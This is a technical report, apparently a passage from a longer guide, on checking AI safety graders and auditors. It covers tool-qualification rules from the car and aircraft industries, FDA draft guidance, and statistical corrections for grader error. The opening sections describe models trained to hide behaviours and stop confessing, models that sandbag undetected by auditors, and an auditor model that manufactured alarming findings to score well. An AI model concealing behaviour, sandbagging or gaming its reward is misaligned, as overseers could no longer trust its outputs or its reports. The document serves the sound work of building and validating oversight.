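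The way researchers plant a behaviour can also change how easy it is to find. Anthropic used two methods to train models with hidden behaviours for AuditBench, a set of 56 models for testing auditors. Models trained on example transcripts initially admitted the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, while those trained on invented documents did so on about 51%. Further training to stop them confessing reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%. An auditor that simply asked each model about its behaviour would therefore seem far more capable on the document-trained models before this further training than on any other group.

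Detection can succeed on some planted cases and fail on harder ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models, even with methods that examined the models' internal workings. The task differed from reading logs, but the result is a reason not to treat the 80% in Hall and Thompson's study as a general detection rate for sandbagging.

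Misses can also share a cause, which breaks the independence assumption in the formula. If GPT-5.6 Sol can't follow background processes, it may miss every agent that used one, and five such cases would be no easier to detect than one. A passage planted in a single transcript also doesn't test for misbehaviour that spans several. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that graders reading one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across transcripts. METR's sweeps covered the records in pieces, although its analysis agents could combine the results and the investigators linked many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To test for such failures, investigators would have to plant parts of a scheme in several transcripts.

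A set of planted cases also needs harmless ones, because an auditor that flags everything would find every planted item. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for planted behaviours. Under their first scoring methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They had to include models with nothing planted to keep false positives low. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs examples of misbehaviour with harmless ones and reports both misses and false alarms.

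Some kinds of misbehaviour are difficult to plant. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that one agent might fail a test of dangerous abilities by mistake while another fails it on purpose, so the transcript alone may not determine the right label. Investigators can more easily plant an action, such as sending a warning or deleting a message, because the transcript shows whether it happened. If they vary how well they hide these actions and report the miss rate for each level, readers can see how quickly detection worsens as the hiding improves and judge which level real cases would resemble.

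## Tool qualification rules from cars and aircraft

The car and aircraft industries had formal rules about test software long before anyone used AI graders. Both require *tool qualification*, a procedure for showing that engineers can rely on a tool for a stated purpose, because a faulty test tool can hide a fault in the product. For example, a program that checks braking distances but reads the wrong column of its data file might pass every car, and its reports would look normal.

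DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires a qualified tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it replaces, according to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. The tool doesn't have to be perfect, which is sensible when it takes over a job that people were already doing. But learned tools often do jobs that nobody was doing. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI agents could easily have improved on a human review of a small sample and still missed something important.

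### Tool impact and error detection in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements by *ASIL* (Automotive Safety Integrity Level), from A to D, with D for the most serious risks. Part 8, clause 11 deals with software tools:

1. Engineers list every use of the tool and classify each use separately.
2. They decide the *tool impact* (TI). It is TI1 if a malfunction could neither put an error into the product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise.
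3. They decide the *tool error detection* level (TD), which reflects how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the tool's wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 anything less.
4. They read off the *tool confidence level* (TCL) from the table below.
5. If the result is TCL2 or TCL3, they qualify the tool.

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
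| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The numbering is easy to misread because TCL1 is the best result. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials* explains that a TCL1 tool needs no qualification.

For the other two levels, the standard accepts four methods of qualification:

- **Confidence from use:** the tool has a documented record of working for the same purpose.
- **Evaluation of the development process:** an assessor examines how the supplier built the tool.
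- **Validation:** tests show that the tool meets its stated requirements.
- **Development to a safety standard:** the supplier built the tool under rules like those for the product itself.

The preferred method depends on the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool and an ASIL D requirement, the standard highly recommends validation, development to a safety standard, or both.

A tool is classified separately for each use. A chipmaker's blog post, *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022), gives the example of a simulator. If engineers use it for quick checks and then repeat the full verification on real hardware, it is TI1. If it replaces some of the hardware tests, it is TI2. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools*, therefore calls claims about "certified tools" a marketing hoax. The supplier can provide supporting material, but the user has to qualify the tool for each use. The same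 caution applies to a published accuracy score for a harm classifier. HarmBench's classifier did well in its own validation but not in the Coin Flip audit.

Guo argues that AI development tools tend to be classified as TD3 because their errors are hard to detect. If a training tool produces a network that confuses traffic lights with other objects, nobody can tell by inspecting the network. Engineers have a fair chance of noticing a malfunction in an ordinary code generator, because its output often won't compile.

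Guo also describes a way to avoid qualification. A team that trains a network on 500 images and tests it on another 500 is at TD3, but with far more images it could claim TD1, which makes the tool TCL1. This seems too generous. Extra test images help only if they include the cases the network gets wrong, and a million images taken in clear weather won't reveal that it fails in fog.

### A qualified model checker at BMW

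*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) applies the procedure to a real test tool. BMW's automated driving system has a backup channel and logic that controls when to switch to it. The researchers checked this logic with NuSMV, a *model checker*, which searches the possible states of a system for any that break a rule. The logic had seven linked parts and more than six thousand potential combinations of states.

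The researchers considered false alarms and missed violations separately. A false alarm would only waste engineers' time, but a missed violation could leave a fault in the car. A violation could be missed if the check never ran or if someone had applied the rules wrongly. To show that the tool would catch real violations, the researchers put faults into the logic, the communication links and the table of expected responses, and confirmed that the tool reported them. They also restricted who could use the tool.

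Injecting faults to test a tool is the same idea as planting test items in transcripts. Schmid and colleagues say that a subset of test cases is sufficient because the aim is to show that the tool is accurate, not to cover every case. That is reasonable for a model checker, which applies one fixed procedure to every state, so if it finds an injected fault in one part of the logic, it will very probably find a similar fault in another. The reasoning is weaker for an AI grader, which may catch a planted threat in English but miss the same threat in Hindi.

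### Inserting an error or failing to find one

The aircraft rules give more weight to whether a tool can put an error into the product or can only overlook one. DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, and a companion document, DO-330, sets the requirements for each kind. DO-330 can also be used outside aircraft software (AdaCore, *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*).

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* gives the example of a program that writes source code from a design model.
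- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could fail to find an error, and the team also cites its results as a reason to cut back some other check or development step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to find an error, but the team doesn't use its results to cut back anything else.

The criterion and the software's safety level together determine the *tool qualification level* (TQL), as Rapita Systems explains. A software failure could be catastrophic at level A but would have only minor effects at level D.

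| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish these standards. The group wrote it to answer complaints from drone makers that qualification was keeping them from using helpful tools. The group replies that most tools are TQL-5 and that their users don't have to document how the tools were built.

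The lighter treatment of test tools makes sense if other checks can catch what they miss. A generator that inserts an error has damaged the product, but when a test tool misses an error, a later test may still find it. AI developers often have no later test. If a grader is the only thing that reads the transcripts, a fault it overlooks is as sure to reach users as an inserted one.

An AI grader can also move from one side of this division to the other, because developers sometimes use its scores to train the system it grades. A grader that scores polite but harmful answers too highly will then train the system to give more of them. The scores aren't literally part of the finished software, but criterion 1 is the closest fit because the grader can now cause a fault as well as miss one.

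DO-330 also limits the regress of tools that check tools. A team that qualifies a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must ask whether the software used to build or verify that tool needs qualification too. Software that checks the tool gets TQL-5, and the tools that support a TQL-5 tool need no qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017).

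That stopping point works for conventional tools, because engineers usually know the right answers to the tests they run on them. It works less well for an AI grader. If a team validated a TQL-5 grader against labels from a second language model, the rule would not require the team to qualify the second model, even though errors in its labels would distort the validation. A team that applies the rule to graders should also require the reference labels to be checked separately.

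### An AI grader with and without a human recheck

Suppose a carmaker runs 100,000 simulated drives of an automated car. An AI grader reads each drive's log and reports whether the car broke a safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from cyclists. It returns "no violation" every time, and the company cites this result as evidence that the car meets an ASIL D requirement.

If nobody rechecks those verdicts, the classification is straightforward. The grader could miss a violation, so it is TI2. No later step would catch the mistake, so it is TD3. The result is TCL3, and the company has to qualify the grader. It can't easily use development to a safety standard, because no supplier builds general language models that way. That leaves validation, which means measuring the grader's error rates on logs with known answers. (The next section covers how to do this.)

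An aircraft maker using the same grader would start from criterion 3, which requires TQL-5. If it also used the verdicts to justify fewer test flights, criterion 2 would apply, and the grader would need TQL-4 for software at level A or B.

Now suppose that people reread a random sample of the logs. If a share $q$ of the passed drives contains a violation, and reviewers recognise every violation they read, the chance that $n$ rechecks find at least one is about

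$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share of passed drives with a violation | Violations missed by the grader | Chance that 300 rechecks find one | Chance that 3,000 rechecks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3% | 26% |

With 300 rechecks, the company could reasonably claim TD2 for a grader that lets through violations in 1% of drives or more, which would lower the result to TCL2, but it couldn't claim this for rarer violations. If the car breaks a rule in one drive in a thousand, there is about a three in four chance that the recheck would miss a broken grader that passes everything. Planted violations would expose that grader immediately, so the company should use both methods.

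Moving from TCL3 to TCL2 also changes little at ASIL D, where the standard highly recommends the same two methods for both levels. It matters more at ASIL C, where a good record of use becomes highly recommended for TCL2 tools.

Under the aircraft rules, the recheck probably doesn't exempt the tool from qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software exempts a test tool only if someone independently verifies its output and confirms the activity the tool has taken over. After 300 rechecks, 99,700 verdicts remain unverified. ISO 26262 gives partial credit for partial checking, which suits AI graders better. But it leaves engineers to judge what counts as "medium" confidence, so a company could easily claim TD2 without doing the calculation above.

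The recheck also needs a rule for what to do when it finds a wrong verdict. One missed violation in 300 suggests several hundred in the full set, so correcting that one verdict isn't enough.

### Assumptions that a learned tool breaks

Both sets of rules assume that a tool has stated requirements, stays at a fixed version and behaves repeatably. Learned tools cause problems for all three assumptions, though some of these problems are avoidable.

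Requirements are the hardest to supply. Validation compares a tool with its specification, and "flag harmful answers" is too vague to serve as one. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) lists the lack of a design specification among the reasons car standards don't fit machine learning. It cites earlier work which found that rules can only partly define even a category like "pedestrian", so engineers also need examples. A written policy with several hundred labelled examples could serve as a grader's specification. It would have gaps, and people would disagree about some of the labels, but a tester could measure the grader against it.

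Keeping a grader at a fixed version mostly takes discipline. If a company rents the grader over the internet, the supplier may change or retire the model. Rewording the prompt also creates a configuration that nobody has validated. The company can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers and freezing the prompt and settings, but it must then repeat the validation whenever it wants a better model. Carmakers already face this problem with conventional tools. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) point out in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* that frequent software updates force carmakers to repeatedly validate the car's software and requalify compilers.

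*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021) treats determinism, meaning that a tool always gives the same output for the same input, as a prerequisite for qualification. AI graders often aren't deterministic, as the jitter in Weng and colleagues' policy study showed, although settings that remove randomness can help.

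But determinism is less valuable for a learned tool than for a conventional one. Engineers want it because it makes test results carry over to later use. A grader with no randomness will give the same verdict on the same log every time, yet it may change that verdict when someone rewords a sentence. Testing assumes that a tool that handles one case correctly will also handle similar cases correctly. The rules hardly need to state this assumption for conventional software, but it is the one that fails most seriously for learned tools. Radlak and colleagues' list also includes this instability.

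Newer standards cover machine learning mainly as part of the product. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, has a clause on confidence in the frameworks and software that engineers use to develop AI models. An AI grader differs because the trained model is itself the test tool. In aviation, SAE and EUROCAE's joint project ARP6983/ED-324 covers machine-learned components in aircraft and air traffic systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance calls for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on new data. This evidence would also help assure graders, but a TQL-5 qualification doesn't require any of it.

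### Verifying every output

One reply is that learned tools need no qualification if qualified people verify everything they produce. Ji (2026) defends language models in safety engineering this way in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, noting that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. The rules support this argument, since aircraft projects typically don't qualify even the compiler, which turns source code into the program that flies, because they test the finished software.

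Ji's reply is a good one for the assistants Ji is writing about, which draft and answer questions about engineering models. An engineer can read a proposed requirement and reject it if it doesn't make sense. But the only way to verify a "no violation" verdict is to read the whole log again, so verifying every verdict would cancel the time the grader saves. At five minutes per drive, verifying 100,000 verdicts would take more than 8,300 hours, or over four working years.

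Verifying only the outputs that the tool flags would take much less work but would not catch the violations it misses, which are the reason for qualifying a test tool. Reviewers who have confirmed hundreds of correct verdicts in a row may also stop reading carefully.

A conventional program can sometimes do the verifying. If a rule sets a minimum distance from cyclists, a short script can measure the distance in every simulated drive, and engineers can qualify the script instead of the grader. This is worth doing wherever a rule is precise enough. The grader is still needed for vaguer questions, such as whether the car drove considerately, where validation is hardest.

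### The FDA's draft guidance on AI-produced evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed rules for a closer equivalent of safety evidence produced by machine learning tools. Its drug centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. In January 2025 the agency published a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, on AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs or to do office work such as drafting a submission.

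The guidance still appears to be a draft. In mid-2026, both FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page and the government's listing of FDA guidance gave that status. The timing of any final version is hard to predict, because the agency has lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, saying that it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work. A final version would still not be legally binding, and it may have a different title, because FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under a recent executive order.

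The draft has seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The amount of evidence depends on the risk assessment, which combines two ratings:

- *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence.
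- *Decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be.

In the draft's clinical example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In a manufacturing example, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the draft rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

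The two ratings resemble the car industry's. Consequence is similar to ASIL, and influence depends on the strength of the other evidence, much as TD depends on the strength of the other checks. The vial example also closely resembles the grader with a random human recheck, and it has the same weakness. Suppose one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20 vials per batch. The sample would catch a machine that underfilled the whole batch, but it has only a 2% chance of including a bad vial. For occasional bad vials, the AI system is still effectively the only check, so its influence is high. A company applying the same reasoning to an AI grader should rate the grader's influence separately for common and rare failures.

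The draft's provisions on the model itself suit learned tools better than the aircraft rules do. For a high-risk model, a company may have to describe the inputs, architecture, features and parameters, as well as the data used to train and tune it. The company should also keep maintaining the model, because performance can change when new data differ from the training data. Details of the model and its training data help an assessor guess where a tool will fail before any test finds the failure. For example, an assessor has reason to expect that two graders trained on much of the same text will miss some of the same problems. Companies that build their own models can provide these details, but a company that rents a general language model as its grader usually can't, because the supplier keeps the training data secret. It would have to rely on testing the grader from outside.

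## Correcting a grader's errors with human labels

A company can measure how often its grader is wrong even if it can't inspect how the grader works. People label a sample of the answers the grader has graded, and the company uses the mistakes they find to correct the grader's count of harmful answers. With enough suitable labels, even a mediocre grader can contribute to a trustworthy estimate of the harm rate.

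### From the observed rate to the true one

A grader flags the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it mistakes for harmful. If $\theta$ is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of harmful answers it catches) and FPR the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

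$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the opening example of 10,000 transcripts, the tool flagged 5.85% of them, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The formula gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1%, which is the true rate. The formula accounts for cases the tool missed, whereas multiplying by precision, as the Coin Flip audit did, does not.

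Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. The paper also shows that misses and false alarms cancel only when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 33% for the tool above. The raw count is too high below that rate and too low above it, so an uncorrected grader makes safe and unsafe systems look more alike than they are.

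The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction is least reliable for graders that are poor at distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones.

### A validation table with mislabelled error rates

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 answers and marked 64.8% as unsafe. Two safety experts then labelled 270 of them. The grader matched the human labels on 234 answers, missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly marked 10 safe ones as unsafe.

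The paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Those figures are 26/270 and 10/270, so both are shares of the whole sample instead of the harmful or the harmless answers alone. The reported precision of 94.4% makes it possible to recover both groups to within an answer or two:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 168 | 10 | 178 |
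| Not flagged | 26 | 66 | 92 |
| Total | 194 | 76 | 270 |

The grader missed 26 of 194 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 of 76 harmless ones, so both error rates are about 13%. Said and Sani describe the grader as "rarely too strict", but false alarms look rare only because the sample contains fewer harmless answers than harmful ones.

The corrected attack success rate is (64.8 − 13.2) / (86.6 − 13.2), or about 70%. This supports Said and Sani's view that the true figure is probably higher than the one they report. The paper's mislabelled error rates happen to give almost the same answer, 70.5%, but they would cause a much larger error for a safer system. If the same grader had flagged 20% of the answers, the corrected figure would be 9% with the right error rates and 19% with the mislabelled ones.

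Lee and colleagues' method gives the corrected rate of 70% a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. The 270 human labels alone give an estimate of 72%, plus or minus 5.4 points, so here the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the grader.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that usually gets more out of the same labels. Suppose a grader flags 8% of 10,000 answers:

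1. The company draws another 500 answers at random from the same source. The grader and human labellers both judge them.
2. The labellers find that the grader missed 14 harmful answers and raised 6 false alarms.
3. The grader's count was therefore too low by 14 − 6 = 8 answers in 500, or 1.6 points.
4. Adding this to the 8% gives an estimate of 9.6%.

With $g$ for the grader's verdicts and $h$ for the human labels (1 for harmful and 0 for harmless), $N$ answers that only the grader judged and $n$ that both judged, the estimate is

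$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j)$$

and its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(h-g)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{N}}$$

In this example, the variances are 0.0397 and 0.0736, so the margin is 1.8 points. If the 500 labels included 48 harmful answers, the labels alone would give the same 9.6% estimate, but with a margin of 2.6 points. The company would need about 1,000 labels to get the margin down to 1.8 points without the grader.

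The method works because the labels only have to measure the grader's mistakes. The sample contained 20 mistakes and 48 harmful answers, and the count of the rarer event varies less from sample to sample. It doesn't matter why the grader makes mistakes, or whether it makes more misses or more false alarms.

The advantage disappears if the mistakes outnumber the harmful answers. The table compares this example with the opening one, in which 1% of the transcripts were harmful and the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Both columns are calculated for 500 labels and 10,000 other graded items, and show margins in percentage points.

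| Method | 9.6% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Corrected-rate formula | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| PPI++ | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With rare harm, the plain method more than doubles the margin, because about 25 false alarms in the sample add far more noise than the five harmful transcripts. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, fixes this with a weight that moves the estimate between the labels alone (0) and the plain method (1). The weight that gives the smallest margin is about 0.78 in the first column and 0.15 in the second. PPI++ is therefore a safer default than the plain version, although in the second column it mostly works by ignoring the grader. (The margins in that column are rough, since the usual formulas are unreliable with only five harmful cases.)

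### How many labels a grader can save

However many answers the grader reads, the saving in human labels has a ceiling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this kind can make $n$ labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. They then show that if the grader is no better at its job than the evaluated system is at its own, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The grader can then at best double the value of the labels, which means saving half of them.

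"No better" has an exact meaning in the theorem. The grader has to be right at least half the time, but its agreement with the true labels must not exceed the evaluated system's score. In a safety test, the score is the share of safe answers, so the limit applies when the grader's wrong verdicts are at least as common as harmful answers. A very safe system meets that condition even if the grader is good. The table shows the ceiling for the grader from the opening example, with its error rates of 10% and 5%:

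| Harmful answers | Wrong verdicts | Most that 500 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 1,130 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 850 |
| 1% | 5.1% | 575 |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 508 |

The same grader saves fewer human labels as a developer makes its system safer. When one answer in a thousand is harmful, the grader saves almost none. Companies most want help at such low rates, because a random sample of 500 labeled answers will probably contain no harmful ones.

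Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling for real models on general-knowledge questions and chatbot conversations. It was below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the gain slightly exceeded two for one model five points less accurate than the grader, but not for stronger models.

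The theorem assumes that people label a uniform random sample, so a company might gain more by sampling some groups of answers more heavily, though this rarely did much better in Dorner and colleagues' tests. A grader can also exceed the limit if it makes far fewer mistakes than the evaluated system. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. This could happen where judging is much easier than answering, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised grader. Such a grader may well be possible for recognising bomb-making instructions, but probably not for recognising subtle manipulation.

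Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when their corrected rate is more precise than the same number of labels used alone. Under this condition, a grader that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers and can read an unlimited number of them must be at least 85% accurate when half the answers are harmful, 93% when a tenth are, and 99% when one in a hundred is. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

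They also suggest choosing how many harmful and harmless answers to label. In the example with 48 harmful answers among 500 labels, their rule gives about 145 harmful answers instead, which would cut the formula's margin from 2.4 points to 2.0. But it is hard to find 145 harmful answers without using the grader. If the company takes them from the answers the grader has flagged, the grader will appear never to miss a harmful answer.

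### Labels that no longer fit

All of these methods assume that something about the labelled answers also holds for the rest, but they differ in what that is. Suppose the company reuses its 500 labels to correct the grader's results on a new batch, in which only 3% of the answers are harmful. The grader still misses 29% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless ones, so it flags 3.4% of the batch. Prediction-powered inference adds the 1.6-point correction from the old labels and estimates 5%. The corrected-rate formula gives 3%, because it uses the two error rates, which haven't changed.

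Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because a company that labels answers once and then monitors its system for months should expect the harm rate to change. But the formula fails if the grader's error rates change, and these often depend on which system wrote the answers, as the Coin Flip audit found for harm classifiers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two AI graders marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the results were:

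| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. If the correction uses the same pair of error rates for both models, it divides the raw gap by J, and −12.7 divided by Qwen's 0.38 gives the −33. The raw gap already had the wrong sign, and the correction nearly tripled it, with an interval that would convince most readers. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval also excluded the true value.

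Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before sharing labels between them. This check would have caught the biology failure but not a milder one in mathematics. There, the two models were practically tied and their difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared formula put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Models can therefore pass the check even when sharing labels is unsafe. Fiedler also asks researchers to publish both error rates with their intervals, and to weaken their claims when the checks give poor results rather than choose the method with the most favourable result.

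Said and Sani's grader may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. On a subset of 150 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers safe, but for Gemini 3 Pro, a relative of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe. If the subset was split evenly between the three models, that gap is only four answers, so it could be chance. If the gap is real, one pair of error rates can't correct all three models' scores.

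The obvious remedy is to collect separate labels for each combination of model and attack, but this takes many labels. With four models and five attacks, as in the Coin Flip audit, there are 20 combinations, so collecting 500 labels for each would take 10,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. Varying the rates is more realistic than using a single pair, but someone still has to choose the groups and learn how well the grader performs in each.

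A company should also adjust its grading prompt on one set of human labels and measure the grader's errors on another. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that a poor predictor doesn't invalidate the result, provided that its predictions don't depend on the labelled data. If the company rewords the prompt until the grades match the 500 labels, the grader will make fewer mistakes on those answers than on new ones, and the correction will be too small.

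### When the labellers disagree

The corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this explicitly, assuming that people agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements.

Said and Sani's two experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, which the paper calls substantial agreement. If each expert called about 72% of the answers harmful, that kappa means they disagreed on about 34 of the 270. The grader differed from the final labels on 36. Much of what the table counts as grader error could therefore be ordinary disagreement between careful people. Settling all 34 cases one way or the other would move the human rate by up to 12 points, and the 5.4-point margin doesn't account for this uncertainty.

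More labels narrow the interval but don't resolve disagreement about which answers are harmful. In the example with 48 harmful answers in 500, the interval ran from 7.8% to 11.4%. A slightly stricter team might label 63 of the same 500 answers harmful. Its estimate would be 12.6%, outside the first team's interval, even though both teams had done the statistics correctly.

A written policy can settle some of these cases in advance. For the rest, labellers could record that either verdict is reasonable, so that the grader's choice isn't counted as an error. The company could then publish two rates, one that counts these borderline answers as harmful and one that doesn't. The gap between them would show how much the result depends on the definition of harm.

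Cheaper labellers don't solve the problem. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A company that replaces its experts with such workers still needs expert labels to correct the workers' errors.

### Correcting for a suspected bias

A developer could look for known biases and remove them one at a time instead of measuring the total error. In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing AI graders. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that in this guidance Google warns of graders that favour longer answers, react to the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar or formatting, and may score related models more highly. Google also warns that graders can miss unsafe answers.

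Such a list helps an auditor decide what to label. An auditor who suspects that a grader prefers long answers can have people label random samples of long and short ones, then compare the grader's errors on each. Removing the preference without labels is riskier, because people may share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on machine-written summaries that people had scored. The human scores also rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method identified from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only where the true ranking didn't share the grader's preference, and an auditor needs reference labels to check whether it does.

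A grader that agrees with people in most cases can still have an important bias. Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader with 95% agreement can score a system up to five points too high or too low, so it could rank two systems wrongly even when their true scores are nearly ten points apart.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Some graders return a confidence score, and a company could send only the doubtful cases to people. This works if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In Said and Sani's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its verdicts an average confidence of 99% but matched the human labels only 87% of the time.

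In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of confidence score with seven open-weight models that graded students' science answers. The first is the confidence the model reports when asked. The second is the number of votes for the winning verdict when the model grades the same answer five times. The third is based on the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no".

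Asking the model how confident it was worked best, with an average gap of 0.17 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.23 for voting and 0.24 for word probability. Voting was the most expensive method and one of the least informative. About 90% of the votes were unanimous, but the models got roughly a quarter of the grades wrong, so at least 15% of the unanimous verdicts must have been wrong.

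Even with the best method, people would have had to grade most of the answers. For the four larger models, a teacher who accepted errors in 10% of the automatic grades could have automated 31% of the grades in one set of short answers, 17% in another, and 4% for long chemistry answers. Of the scores from the first and third methods, 86% were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have sent few cases to a person. A company has to set its threshold from the scores its own grader produces and check it against human labels. Frontier models may be better calibrated than these, but the 0.99 from Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests a company shouldn't assume so.

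When a grader is unsure about a case, sending it to a person is much better than leaving it out. Dorner and colleagues warn that skipping more of these cases for some systems than for others biases the comparison. A chatbot whose harmful answers are mostly ambiguous would look safer than one whose harmful answers are blatant.

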